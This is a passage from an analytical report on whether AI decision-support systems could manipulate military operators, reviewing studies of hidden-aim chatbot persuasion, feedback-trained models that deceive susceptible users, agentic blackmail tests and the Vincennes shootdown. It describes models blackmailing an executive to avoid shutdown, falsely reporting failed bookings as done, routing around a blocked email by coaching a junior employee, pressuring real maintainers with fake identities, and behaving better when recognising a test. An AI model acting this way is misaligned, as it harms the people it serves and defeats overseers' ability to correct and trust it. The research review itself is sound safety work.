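An officer could rely on the system for routine work and, before an irreversible decision, seek confirmation that does not come through it. If she doubted all 500 recommendations, she would spend most of her time checking sound advice and might have less time for the two that mattered. Checking selectively depends on recognising an important decision in time, which the watch officer failed to do.

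### Operators who may never learn the answer

All of these experiments used easier targets than a trained military staff. Li and Yin's participants earned $1.20, plus a $1 bonus for high accuracy, so they had little reason to spend time questioning an explanation. A watch officer answers for her decisions and may know the subject well, but her circumstances could also make her more dependent on the system. A position paper by Fan and colleagues cites research in which people check AI advice more closely when errors have serious consequences, but also research in which they tend to follow it under tight deadlines. The watch officer faces both conditions at once, and none of these experiments tested that combination.

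The games were also short. Guo and Yang's participants spent about an hour on their task, while an officer may use the same system for months. Long experience could help her notice unusual behaviour, but if Guo and Yang's formula holds, it would also make her lose less trust in the system after a single error.

Feedback may be the most important difference. The quiz players came to distrust the assistant because they learned the correct answer after every round. An officer may never find out that the advice was wrong. If the strike destroys the depot and the damage report does not mention the trucks, she may record the mission as a success. In the trust example, an undiscovered error after ten correct answers would count as an eleventh correct answer, and trust would rise from 0.917 to 0.923.

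A lack of feedback would also make the attacker's task harder. In "Learning to Lie", the attacking program knew the correct answer in every round and had precise records of who was right. In a command post, nobody may know for days whether a recommendation was sound, and the officer does not divide points to show how much she trusts each source. Musaffar and colleagues consider their attack "largely ineffective in real-world scenarios" for reasons like these.

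Their judgment applies to an attacker that needs to know who was right. Li and Yin's method needed only the case, the advice, the explanation and the person's decision, and a decision-support system could routinely log all four. Their four models each used 630 to 1,200 decisions. An operations centre that logged 50 responses to recommendations a day would collect 1,200 in 24 days. Military decisions vary more than repeated judgments about income, so a useful model would probably need more data. Li and Yin recommend securing records of how people respond to AI advice, because anyone who obtains them could train a similar model.

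## Chatbots with a hidden aim, and whether knowing the person helps

If a chatbot could steer people after one short instruction, an attacker would not need 1,200 logged decisions. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this with 233 people. Participants discussed a choice between four options with OpenAI's GPT-4o. For about two-thirds of them, the model had hidden instructions to lead them away from the best option.

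### Bad advice on purchases and personal problems

Half the participants considered purchases: a fitness tracker, a weight-loss supplement and a clothes shop. The other half considered personal problems: poor self-image, a quarrel with a friend and a demanding boss. In each invented situation, the researchers had designed one option to be the best and three to be harmful, for example through hidden costs or advice that encouraged self-blame. Participants rated the options from 1 to 10, chatted with the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

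The assistant came in three versions. The neutral agent had instructions to help the participant find the most suitable option. The manipulative agent had to promote one harmful option while appearing impartial. The strategy-enhanced agent had the same aim, plus a list of eleven tactics from research on manipulation, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency.

The first four rows of the table give shares of decisions, and the last two give shares of participants.

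| Outcome | Neutral | Manipulative | Strategy-enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: shifted to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Personal problems: shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal problems: shifted to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Purchases: mentioned an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
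| Personal problems: mentioned an ulterior motive | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed tables. Its abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two entries, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

The rows for shifts to a harmful option also count switches from one harmful option to another. When decisions that stayed on a harmful option are included too, participants ended with a harmful option in 85% of purchase decisions after talking to the manipulative agent, compared with 52% after talking to the neutral agent.

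The 52% suggests that the best option was not always obvious. One "harmful" fitness tracker had better features and a higher customer rating than the best option, but cost $160 when the budget was $150. The best option worked best with Android phones, but the imaginary buyer had an iPhone. Many sensible people might pay the extra ten dollars. The comparison between agents is still sound, because the researchers assigned people to agents at random and everyone saw the same options.

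Across both kinds of decision, 23 of the 154 people who talked to a manipulative agent (15%) mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Sabour and colleagues counted remarks in answers to open questions and did not ask about this directly, so others may have had suspicions they didn't write down. Most participants described the manipulative agents as helpful, though for purchases the share was 78.9% with the strategy-enhanced agent, compared with 97.5% with the neutral one.

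### Why the list of tactics added so little

The strategy-enhanced agent did no better than the agent that had only an aim, probably because GPT-4o had already learned ordinary sales techniques from the human writing in its training data and used them once it had a goal. The tactics the strategy-enhanced agent chose from its list were mostly familiar. In the purchase conversations, 82% of its replies associated the product with pleasant feelings, changed the subject, presented a drawback as a benefit or complimented the user. It invented evidence in 3.9% of replies and created false urgency in 3.0%. All three agents also had to keep each reply to one or two sentences, which left little room for elaborate tactics.

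The list may also have made buyers more suspicious of the agent. Eleven of 38 buyers mentioned an ulterior motive in the strategy-enhanced agent, compared with five of 38 for the plain manipulative one. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, the added suspicion might have cancelled some added persuasion.

The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Each group made 114 purchase decisions, so the difference between 59.6% and 61.4% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, and more after accounting for each person making three decisions. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would usually take nearly 1,500 independent decisions per group. The ratings are also inconclusive. The effect on ratings of the promoted option, measured against the neutral agent, was larger with the list for purchases (a Cohen's d of 0.68, against 0.48 without the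 list) but smaller for personal problems (0.34, against 0.56).

This means that whoever sets a system's aim may not need expertise in psychology to manipulate operators. A contractor or intruder who could change the system's instructions would already have the most important thing they need.

### Personality scores in every group

The trial cannot show whether knowing the person helps, because all three agents, including the neutral one, had each participant's Big Five personality scores. Comparing the manipulative and neutral agents therefore measures only the effect of the aim.

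The personality scores came from participants' own answers to a ten-item questionnaire, which probably gave better information than a system could extract from an officer's e-mail. Sabour and colleagues justify supplying the scores by arguing that existing AI systems can predict personality accurately enough, but the weak correlations in the studies of written messages make that doubtful.

Two details hint that the scores were not worth much. According to the published prompts, only the strategy-enhanced agent had instructions to analyse the weaknesses in a participant's personality before each reply, and it gained nothing measurable from doing so. (The paper's description of its methods credits both manipulative agents with this kind of reasoning, so the difference between them may have been smaller.)

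The researchers also looked for traits that predicted who would make worse choices. None of the Big Five traits predicted this in either kind of decision. Two other traits reached statistical significance. People with lower self-esteem did worse on purchases, and people with a stronger sense of social obligation did better on personal problems. But the researchers tested 27 terms for background, traits and circumstances in each kind of decision, and 54 tests would produce two or three such results by chance. The analysis also pooled all three agents, so it measured who did badly in general, not who was easiest to manipulate.

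A language model can tailor its arguments to someone. Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, gave assistants harmful aims and had them talk to simulated users with invented personalities. One assistant discouraged a user from reporting misconduct at work by warning that he could end up stuck in a dead-end job, and it joked about protecting his dog's food supply. The experiment shows that assistants will use personal details when they have them, but because the users were also language models, it provides little evidence about whether people would give way to such arguments.

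Pi and colleagues also tested software for detecting manipulative assistants. When asked for a yes or no, it missed 73% of them on average but almost never flagged a harmless one. When it instead scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and the researchers set a low threshold for flagging, it missed 20%. They chose the threshold that worked best on these conversations, so the software would probably miss more in new ones.

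### Debates with and without personal data

A better test of personalisation varies what the chatbot knows and holds its aim constant. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, in which 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4 online. In half of the conditions, one side received basic demographic information about its opponent.

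When GPT-4 had the information, its opponents had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards its position than people who debated a human (p < 0.01). For example, if 30% of people moved towards a human opponent's view, about 44% would move towards GPT-4's. Without the information, GPT-4 still did better than the human debaters, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.31).

The published odds suggest that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive, but they don't establish by how much. Both results compare GPT-4 with people, and one comparison can reach significance while another misses it even if the two effects are similar. The more relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it.

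In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of making a model more persuasive, with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion increased a model's effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%. These are relative gains, so a conversation that would otherwise move someone by 10 points might move them by 15.1 or 12.7. The researchers concluded that both methods mattered more than personalisation or using a larger model.

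The two findings can both be true. Personal data could give a model a real advantage, though a smaller one than training it to persuade. The later experiments deserve more weight on the size of that advantage, because they had about 94 times as many participants and did not depend on a single model. They also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made their statements less accurate. A headquarters system trained to win acceptance from officers could therefore become a worse source of facts, even if nobody gave it a hostile aim.

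Both studies measured opinions. Knowing about an officer's debt might make a threat more effective, even if a few demographic facts do little to improve a political argument. Neither study covered a case like the watch officer's, in which the system used her habits to decide where to place a report and hardly needed to argue.

### AI against expert persuaders

If personal data adds little, something else must explain why chatbots persuade so well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. The researchers first released it in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey from September.

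In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. The AI partners were six models, from GPT-4o to the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information.

The table gives the average shift each human group produced, beyond the shift after a chat on a neutral topic, and how many more points the AI added.

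| Human persuaders | Number of people | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The last row compares them only with the AI conversations in the same experiment. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to the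 AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

The AI's advantage came largely from the amount it could write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it still persuaded people, but its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

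With the limit, the AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the 13 groups of conversations in the first two experiments, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Group averages fit a line much more closely than individual results do, and the limit changed speed and length as well as the number of claims. Still, both findings suggest that people were responding to the volume of information.

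Participants did not respond much to the accuracy of their partner's claims. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false also had almost no relation to whether participants felt the partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). This resembles the earlier experiment in which people who relied on an AI's explanation trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones.

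The AI did all this without knowing its targets well. The persuaders and participants were strangers, and the AI's lead over human persuaders hardly depended on who the participant was. Of the 14 characteristics the researchers examined, only the participant's initial opinion and knowledge of the issue clearly changed the lead. It was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among people who knew more. These figures only compare the AI with human persuaders, so some kinds of people could still be easier for both to persuade.

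In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. People were therefore willing to act on what the AI told them, although £1 is a very low stake.

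When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. This decline would limit a propaganda campaign, but it would not protect the watch officer, because the manipulation would need to affect the officer's decision for only ten minutes.

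### What withholding personal data would remove

A headquarters that kept all personal information from its decision-support system would still be vulnerable if the system argued fluently for a hidden aim. Two other experiments support this. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. Paid human advisers also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but less effectively.

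Greubel and colleagues also presented the chatbot as a bank's product and disclosed the bank's interest, but this did not weaken the chatbot's influence. Telling officers that a contractor profits from completed missions might therefore do little to protect them. Disclosed influence also looks less like manipulation in the strict sense, but the investor still ends up with the worse fund.

*The Illusion of Choice* tested something closer to a compromised military system. People made decisions with the help of a language model that looked up documents before answering. The researchers planted misleading documents and gave the model hidden instructions to slant the evidence. In the worst case, people's accuracy fell by 50 percentage points. AI agents making the same decisions lost up to 28 points, so replacing the person with software would only have reduced the damage. The task was artificial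 and had known correct answers, whereas a staff officer can often check a summary against a source the attacker does not control.

Withholding personal data would still be worthwhile. Without the roster and the log of the watch officer's habits, her system could not save its interference for the nights when she was exhausted. It would have to interfere with rested officers too, or time its attempts by another clue, such as the hour or the type of target. The extra attempts on alert staff would make discovery more likely. Withholding the data may therefore help mainly by making hostile behaviour less selective, rather than less persuasive.

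The trials in this section give little evidence of how much that selectivity helps an attacker, because they used personal facts to write arguments, rather than a record of someone's habits to choose timing and layout. The closest evidence is the simulation by Dezfouli and colleagues, in which an adversary lost most of its advantage when it used the wrong model of the player. An adviser could also learn a good deal about an officer from the conversation itself, even without a file on her.

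The limit on the AI's messages suggests that a headquarters could also restrict how much a system writes when it recommends an irreversible action, for instance to three claims, each with a link to its source. An officer could check three claims in ten minutes but not 37. A length limit would not have stopped the system from hiding the report on the trucks by ranking it fourth, so the headquarters would also need rules on what the system must always show first.

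### Trained, tired and hurried people

None of these trials were designed to test military staff, tired participants or decisions under time pressure. Sabour and colleagues recruited through WeChat and Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, and excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental illness. This was a proper precaution, but it removed some of the people who might be easiest to manipulate. The participants also had no money or reputation at stake, so they had little reason to resist a plausible suggestion.

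In the personal problems in Sabour and colleagues' trial, participants tended to make worse choices in later scenarios than in earlier ones, though the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Sabour and colleagues suggest that people had become less wary of the AI's advice, but fatigue or boredom after most of an hour could also have worsened their choices. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for fatigue in their 2026 experiments, but only among the human persuaders, whose performance did not decline over successive conversations.

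The closest evidence on trained professionals comes from business. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When they challenged a model's analysis, it produced more arguments instead of reconsidering, adding appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. Consultants, like staff officers, assess written analysis for a living and are trained to question doubtful recommendations. An officer who questions her system may get a longer and more convincing defence of the same mistake, and spend several of her ten minutes reading it.

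Time pressure could make an officer more or less vulnerable to manipulation. She has less time to check claims, but also less time to read them, and the AI's advantage over expert persuaders depended on people reading a lot of text. Compared with a volunteer who has 15 free minutes, a hurried officer may be harder to argue into a bad decision but easier to mislead with a short list in the wrong order.

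## Language models that exploited a personal weakness without being told to

In the chatbot trials, the model's instructions included the hidden aim. But training may also reward manipulation that nobody asked for, or a model doing ordinary office work may find someone's secret and use it. Researchers have produced both results, almost always with simulated or fictional targets.

### Training on users' approval

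Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of training a model on chat users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users, who wanted help with a personal problem or a booking, an opinion on politics, or advice on whether to try something risky.

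The simulated users scored the model's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-scoring sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model to write more like the first group and less like the second, then repeated the process with the new version.

The model began behaving harmfully within a few rounds of training, although nobody had told it to manipulate anyone. Users gave low scores when they heard that the booking tool had failed, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk users out of the trip instead, such as by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The model also encouraged a pharmacist with a gambling habit to sell medication from her workplace and called her plan clever. Larger models, from Google's Gemma 2 family, also became much more harmful after the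 same training.

### When only 2% of users are susceptible

In those first runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for people seeking help with a problem. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed susceptible users with others who did not reward harmful encouragement. The model could read notes that described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the rest appropriate advice.

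A simple inequality shows why training would favour this selectivity. Let p be the probability that a user is susceptible, G the points a harmful reply gains with a susceptible user, and L the points it loses with anyone else. A harmful reply raises the average score only if:

p × G > (1 − p) × L

If the model's only information is that 2% of users are susceptible, G has to be more than 49 times L for manipulation to be worthwhile. If the notes raise the probability for a particular user to 90%, G only has to exceed one-ninth of L. Failed attempts count against the model here, as in the earlier false-alarm example, so the notes on each user make manipulation worthwhile.

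The word "gullible" might have made the task too easy, so the researchers also ran versions without it, in which half the users were susceptible. In one version, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target those labeled "gullible", perhaps because its safety training made it more careful with people described that way. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, and the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

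The colour result shows that a system in a command post would not need a concept of fatigue or weakness to exploit tired officers. If officers on the night shift approved recommendations less critically, training on approvals could teach a model to treat them differently, even if nobody had labelled them as tired.

This experiment covers all four steps of the manipulation threat, and the model's aim came from training. Its main weakness is that the users were programs, and the researchers decided which of them would reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real users would have to reward bad advice. They also cite another group's study that found similar effects at lower stakes with feedback from real people.

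When the researchers asked one version of the model to write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, and the researchers used an extreme prompt to get detailed explanations. Still, training can reinforce harmful behavior in a model whose written reasoning sounds well-meaning.

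### Remedies that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when the examples made up 75% of the data.

The researchers then tried four versions of a filter that used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the personal-problem and political conversations, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

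A military developer could face the same problem. Even if the developer removed every false statement from a decision-support system's training data, the system could still learn to put an accurate but unwelcome report fourth on a list.

### The e-mail agent and the affair

In its "Agentic Misalignment" experiment, published in June 2025, the AI company Anthropic gave existing models, with no special training, the job of handling a fictional company's e-mail. A model could read in the messages that an executive named Kyle planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Anthropic's own model, Claude, threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle agreed to "cancel the 5pm wipe", according to a reply quoted in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security.

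Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail* reports a rate of 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

According to the same article, Anthropic cautioned that the researchers had designed the test so that a model had to use blackmail to protect its goals, whereas a real workplace would offer many other options, such as making an ethical argument. Anthropic also said the results did not represent typical or likely behaviour in the ways people were then using these models.

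A later rerun of the test, described in the forum post *From 8B to Frontier*, helps separate the causes. The standard scenario combined a threat of replacement with a conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans. When only the threat remained, small models almost never used blackmail (0–1%). DeepSeek Chat, a larger model, used it in 24% of runs, compared with 72% in the standard scenario. Most of the blackmail therefore depended on the researchers' combination of pressures, although the threat alone sometimes led at least one model to blackmail.

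### The same test on newer models

The rerun covered 22 models from nine developers, with 100 runs for each set of instructions. One set added an instruction not to jeopardise human safety. The table shows how often selected models used blackmail with and without that instruction.

| Model | Standard instructions | With the safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
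| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used blackmail in 95% of runs with standard instructions, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 in 71%. The post has not been peer reviewed, and another language model classified the responses, but the differences between developers are far too large to be due to chance. Being new is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will do on this test. An armed force would need results for the model it uses, under the instructions the model will have in service.

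Anthropic attributes the earlier failures mainly to gaps in safety training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, without the tools an e-mail agent uses. They tried several kinds of additional training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured its average rate of misconduct in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

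Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing similar temptations reduced the average only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included ethical reasons for refusing, it fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well despite being quite different from the tests. In a separate experiment, documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

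heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has received full marks on the misalignment test. A perfect score can still reflect a fix that works only in situations like those tested. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that, in situations very different from the test, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which had no such training.

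### Steering a frightened colleague

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for other failures in 14 recent models. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 was an office assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic. It found evidence that a safety claim due for publication was misleading and reported this to managers, who told it to drop the matter. After the company published the claim, the model tried to email outside auditors, but the company's system blocked the message.

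In its private reasoning, Atlas then identified Jenny, a junior researcher, as "scared but possibly willing to act". It sent her a link to the evidence and warned that the link might soon disappear. It told her that researchers at other companies were relying on the claim, and that a question from her would fit naturally into a discussion they were having. When she asked for help with the wording, it drafted a question that would not look like whistleblowing, and she posted it.

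This resembles the watch officer's case more than blackmail does. Atlas estimated the emotional state of a colleague, Jenny, and chose what to tell her and when, using information that was accurate within the story. But it also openly gave her its reasons, warned her that she could lose her job and said it would not ask her to sacrifice her career. Jenny had also approached Atlas several times. Some of this was ordinary persuasion, which is hard to separate from manipulation here.

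Another model played Jenny, so the simulation does not show that a real employee would have agreed. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automatic way to count this kind of coaching and gave no rate for it. They found similar or more blatant behaviour in some runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Two incidents with real targets

Lynch and colleagues also describe a real incident involving matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. An autonomous AI agent submitted code, and one of the volunteers who decide which changes to accept rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

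The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes how an agent taking a hacking test created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, but the institute had given it open internet access and turned off its developer's safeguards against cyber misuse. The institute could not establish how far the agent had treated the situation as fictional.

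The agent in AISI's test was Anthropic's Mythos 5. The company's models had succeeded on the blackmail test but had evidently not learned to avoid every kind of pressure on people. These incidents are stronger evidence than the simulations are that an agent may try to pressure real people. Neither incident shows that an agent estimated a target's stress or fatigue, or that the pressure worked.

### Contrived scenarios and role-play

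Critics object that the blackmail scenario is contrived. It presents an affair, an imminent shutdown and an e-mail account to a model trained on many stories about rogue computers, so the model may just be continuing the story. Lawfare replies that the researchers designed the scenario but did not script the model's response.

Anthropic's own findings support the critics more than that reply suggests. Kutasov and colleagues believe that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs behave in fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The improvement after training on stories about well-behaved AIs also supports their explanation.

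But role-play does not make the behaviour harmless. If an agent sends a threat because threats are common in thrillers, the recipient may still give in. A prompt from a real operations centre could also resemble a thriller, with secrets, a deadline and lives at stake. The objection is a much stronger reason not to treat the percentages as forecasts. A 96% rate in a scenario designed to leave few alternatives gives almost no indication of how often an e-mail agent would try blackmail in an ordinary year. Lynch and colleagues similarly describe their tests as early warning signs and note that they deliberately searched for failures.

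An artificial scenario can also make a model look safer than it is. In the rerun, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the blackmail scenario as a test in every run, and a commenter on the post suggested this might explain its perfect score. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being tested, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Recognising the test therefore explains part of Sonnet 4.5's good score, although 7% is far below Claude Opus 4's 96%.

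Suspecting a test does not always improve behaviour, either. In another of their scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. Twenty runs are too few to show whether the suspicion made a difference.

### What changes in a command post

A decision-support system that only ranks reports cannot send a threat. Blackmail would also be a poor tactic against an officer with a security clearance, because she would know she was being threatened and could report it. The behaviour Williams and colleagues found is more relevant, since a ranking tool could treat uncritical officers differently without sending any unusual message.

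The pressures on the software would also be different in a headquarters. When the watch officer halts a strike, she may interfere with a goal in the software's instructions, such as completing the mission, but she doesn't threaten to replace the software. The most relevant test would therefore keep the goal conflict and remove the threat of replacement.

Safety training may carry over poorly to this setting. Claude 4's chat training did not prepare it well for using tools, and a classified targeting system is even further from ordinary chat. Military products also usually run under their own names, which could weaken the effect of safety training that a developer has tied to a named character, if the result for Claude Sonnet 4 applies to other models.

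Training a model on its users' approval would be riskier in a headquarters than in most laboratories. Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally has no information about the paid workers who rate its answers, so it can learn only tricks that work on average. A decision-support system, however, could have the shift roster and a record of each officer's past decisions. If 2% of operators were vulnerable, that would be one person in a headquarters of 50. But the risk arises only if a developer trains the system on the officers' responses. A system that stays fixed after delivery cannot learn this way in service, though the supplier could still train the next version on feedback from many headquarters.

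Officers' growing trust could make the feedback worse over time. Annett and Giordano argue that people question a military system less as it proves fast and consistent. Officers' approvals would then be weaker evidence that its advice was sound.

Armed forces have long dealt with people who misuse authorised access, but *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that government insider-risk programmes have not yet adapted to AI models that could do the same. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose tracking such behaviour the way intelligence agencies track other threats. They list the manipulation of vulnerable users and operators among seven warning signs, and grade the evidence from level 0 (normal operation) to level 5 (control has fundamentally failed). At level 1, the signs have appeared only in research, while level 2 covers isolated incidents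 in deployed systems or several research findings that point the same way. The simulations and the matplotlib incident would fit level 2 for AI in general, but no publicly known incident from a command post would justify even level 2 for military decision support.

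## Mistaken shootdowns: the Vincennes, the Patriot batteries and the training that followed

A trained crew using a working computer can make a fatal mistake without anyone manipulating them. In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew mistook for a fighter. In 2003 US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly jets. Official inquiries examined both cases, and the Vincennes case helped to start a Navy research programme on training crews for such situations. The cases and the research show which human weaknesses a manipulator could exploit and how far training might protect against this.

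### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and displays them in the combat information centre. On the morning of 3 July, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai with about 290 people on board. Iranian fighter jets used the same airport.

The table follows the timeline in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Navy specialists recovered the aircraft's movements from the ship's data tapes.

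| Time (GMT) | The aircraft | In the combat information centre |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away, at 900 feet | Radar detects it |
| 06:50 | 40 miles away | An operator reports an F-14 fighter; radio warnings get no answer |
| 06:51 | 28 miles away | The captain tells his superiors he will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles away, climbing through 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
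| 06:53:45 | 15 miles away, still climbing | Altitude reports, correct until now, soon describe a descent |
| 06:54:05 | Above 12,000 feet, still climbing | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet | Two missiles hit |

Captain Rogers learned of the possible threat about four minutes before he fired, and had less than a minute to make the final decision. Meanwhile, one of his guns had jammed, and the ship heeled over in a full-rudder turn at 30 knots to aim the other one.

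The fighter label came from a single radio reply. Military crews use identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which signals an aircraft and reads the code it sends back. The airliner was correctly sending a Mode III code, but an operator also picked up one Mode II reply, with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. His equipment did not track moving aircraft automatically, so it may still have been signaling the area around the airport, where a military aircraft on the ground could have replied. He announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label into the system. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial.

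The large screens that the captain and his senior officers shared could not show altitude, so someone had to read the numbers on a small display at an individual console to see whether an aircraft was climbing. The petty officer who coordinated track information repeatedly reported, by some accounts shouting, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. His own console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats had the same numbers in front of him but passed on the report without checking it, later testifying that he "had no reason to doubt them."

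The Vincennes crew trusted one another over the machine, so this was not automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* uses the case to illustrate the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to rely on it. The inquiry does not support the paper's claim that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew overruled it. Admiral William Crowe, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The system held the correct altitude and the Mode III code, which an attacker could also have sent, but it gave the crew no advice to reject.

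### Expectation, stress and a default label

The Navy sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the reports differed so much from the data. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is certain of what is happening misperceives whatever doesn't fit. The crew had strong expectations because intelligence had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. General George Crist, who headed the US command for the region, accepted scenario fulfillment, along with fatigue, combat stress and tension, as the most reasonable explanation.

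It remains an inference, because the medical team arrived after the hearings had closed and nobody had measured the petty officer's stress during the engagement. The inquiry also had no flight recorder or wreckage to examine. The US military was investigating itself, although the ship's tapes contradicted the crew's accounts.

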